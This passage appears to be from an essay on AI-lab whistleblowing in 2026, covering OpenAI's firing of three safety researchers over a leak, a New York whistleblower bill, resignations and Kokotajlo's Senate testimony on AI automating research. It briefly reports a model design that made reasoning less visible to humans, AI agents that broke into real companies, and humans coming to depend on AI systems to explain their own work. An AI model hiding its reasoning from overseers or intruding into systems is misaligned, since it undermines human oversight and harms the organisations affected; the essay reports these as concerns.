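Confidentiality limits what people can say, even without a ban on criticism. OpenAI fired Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October after looking for the source of an article about Astra's design, which reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning less visible to humans. The company's security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones and show private messages, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three deny breaking any rules. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant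 breach of trust’*, OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that spirited debates about safety happen there every day.

Whoever is right, a researcher who watched this would be careful about discussing a model's design with outsiders. Describing a company's culture or one's own fears is much safer, which may be why the resignations of 2026 contained so many opinions and so few facts that outsiders could check. One of the New York bills would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties that AI companies pay after a reported violation. That would reward someone who exposes a broken law, but it wouldn't help someone like Robinson, who complained about practices that may be legal.

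The public may also tire of unsupported predictions but still pay attention to warnings that fit recent events. Robinson began his essay by admitting that resigning from an AI company in protest had become "something of a cliché". By then Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and others had been warning about AI for up to three years without persuading Congress to act. Yet Coxon, who came after most of them, attracted more attention than anyone else who left that year. His warnings were mostly familiar, but his colleagues confirmed them, and AI agents had recently broken into real companies.

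Staff will also lose bargaining power if AI agents take over more of their work. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told senators that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and he gave about a 50 percent chance that it will be doing the whole research process by the end of 2028. People would then resemble the board of a company whose employees are all AI systems, and would depend on those systems to explain what was happening. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit, which would have left the company without a workforce. If the staff of a company like the one Kokotajlo describes quit, it would lose only its supervisors.
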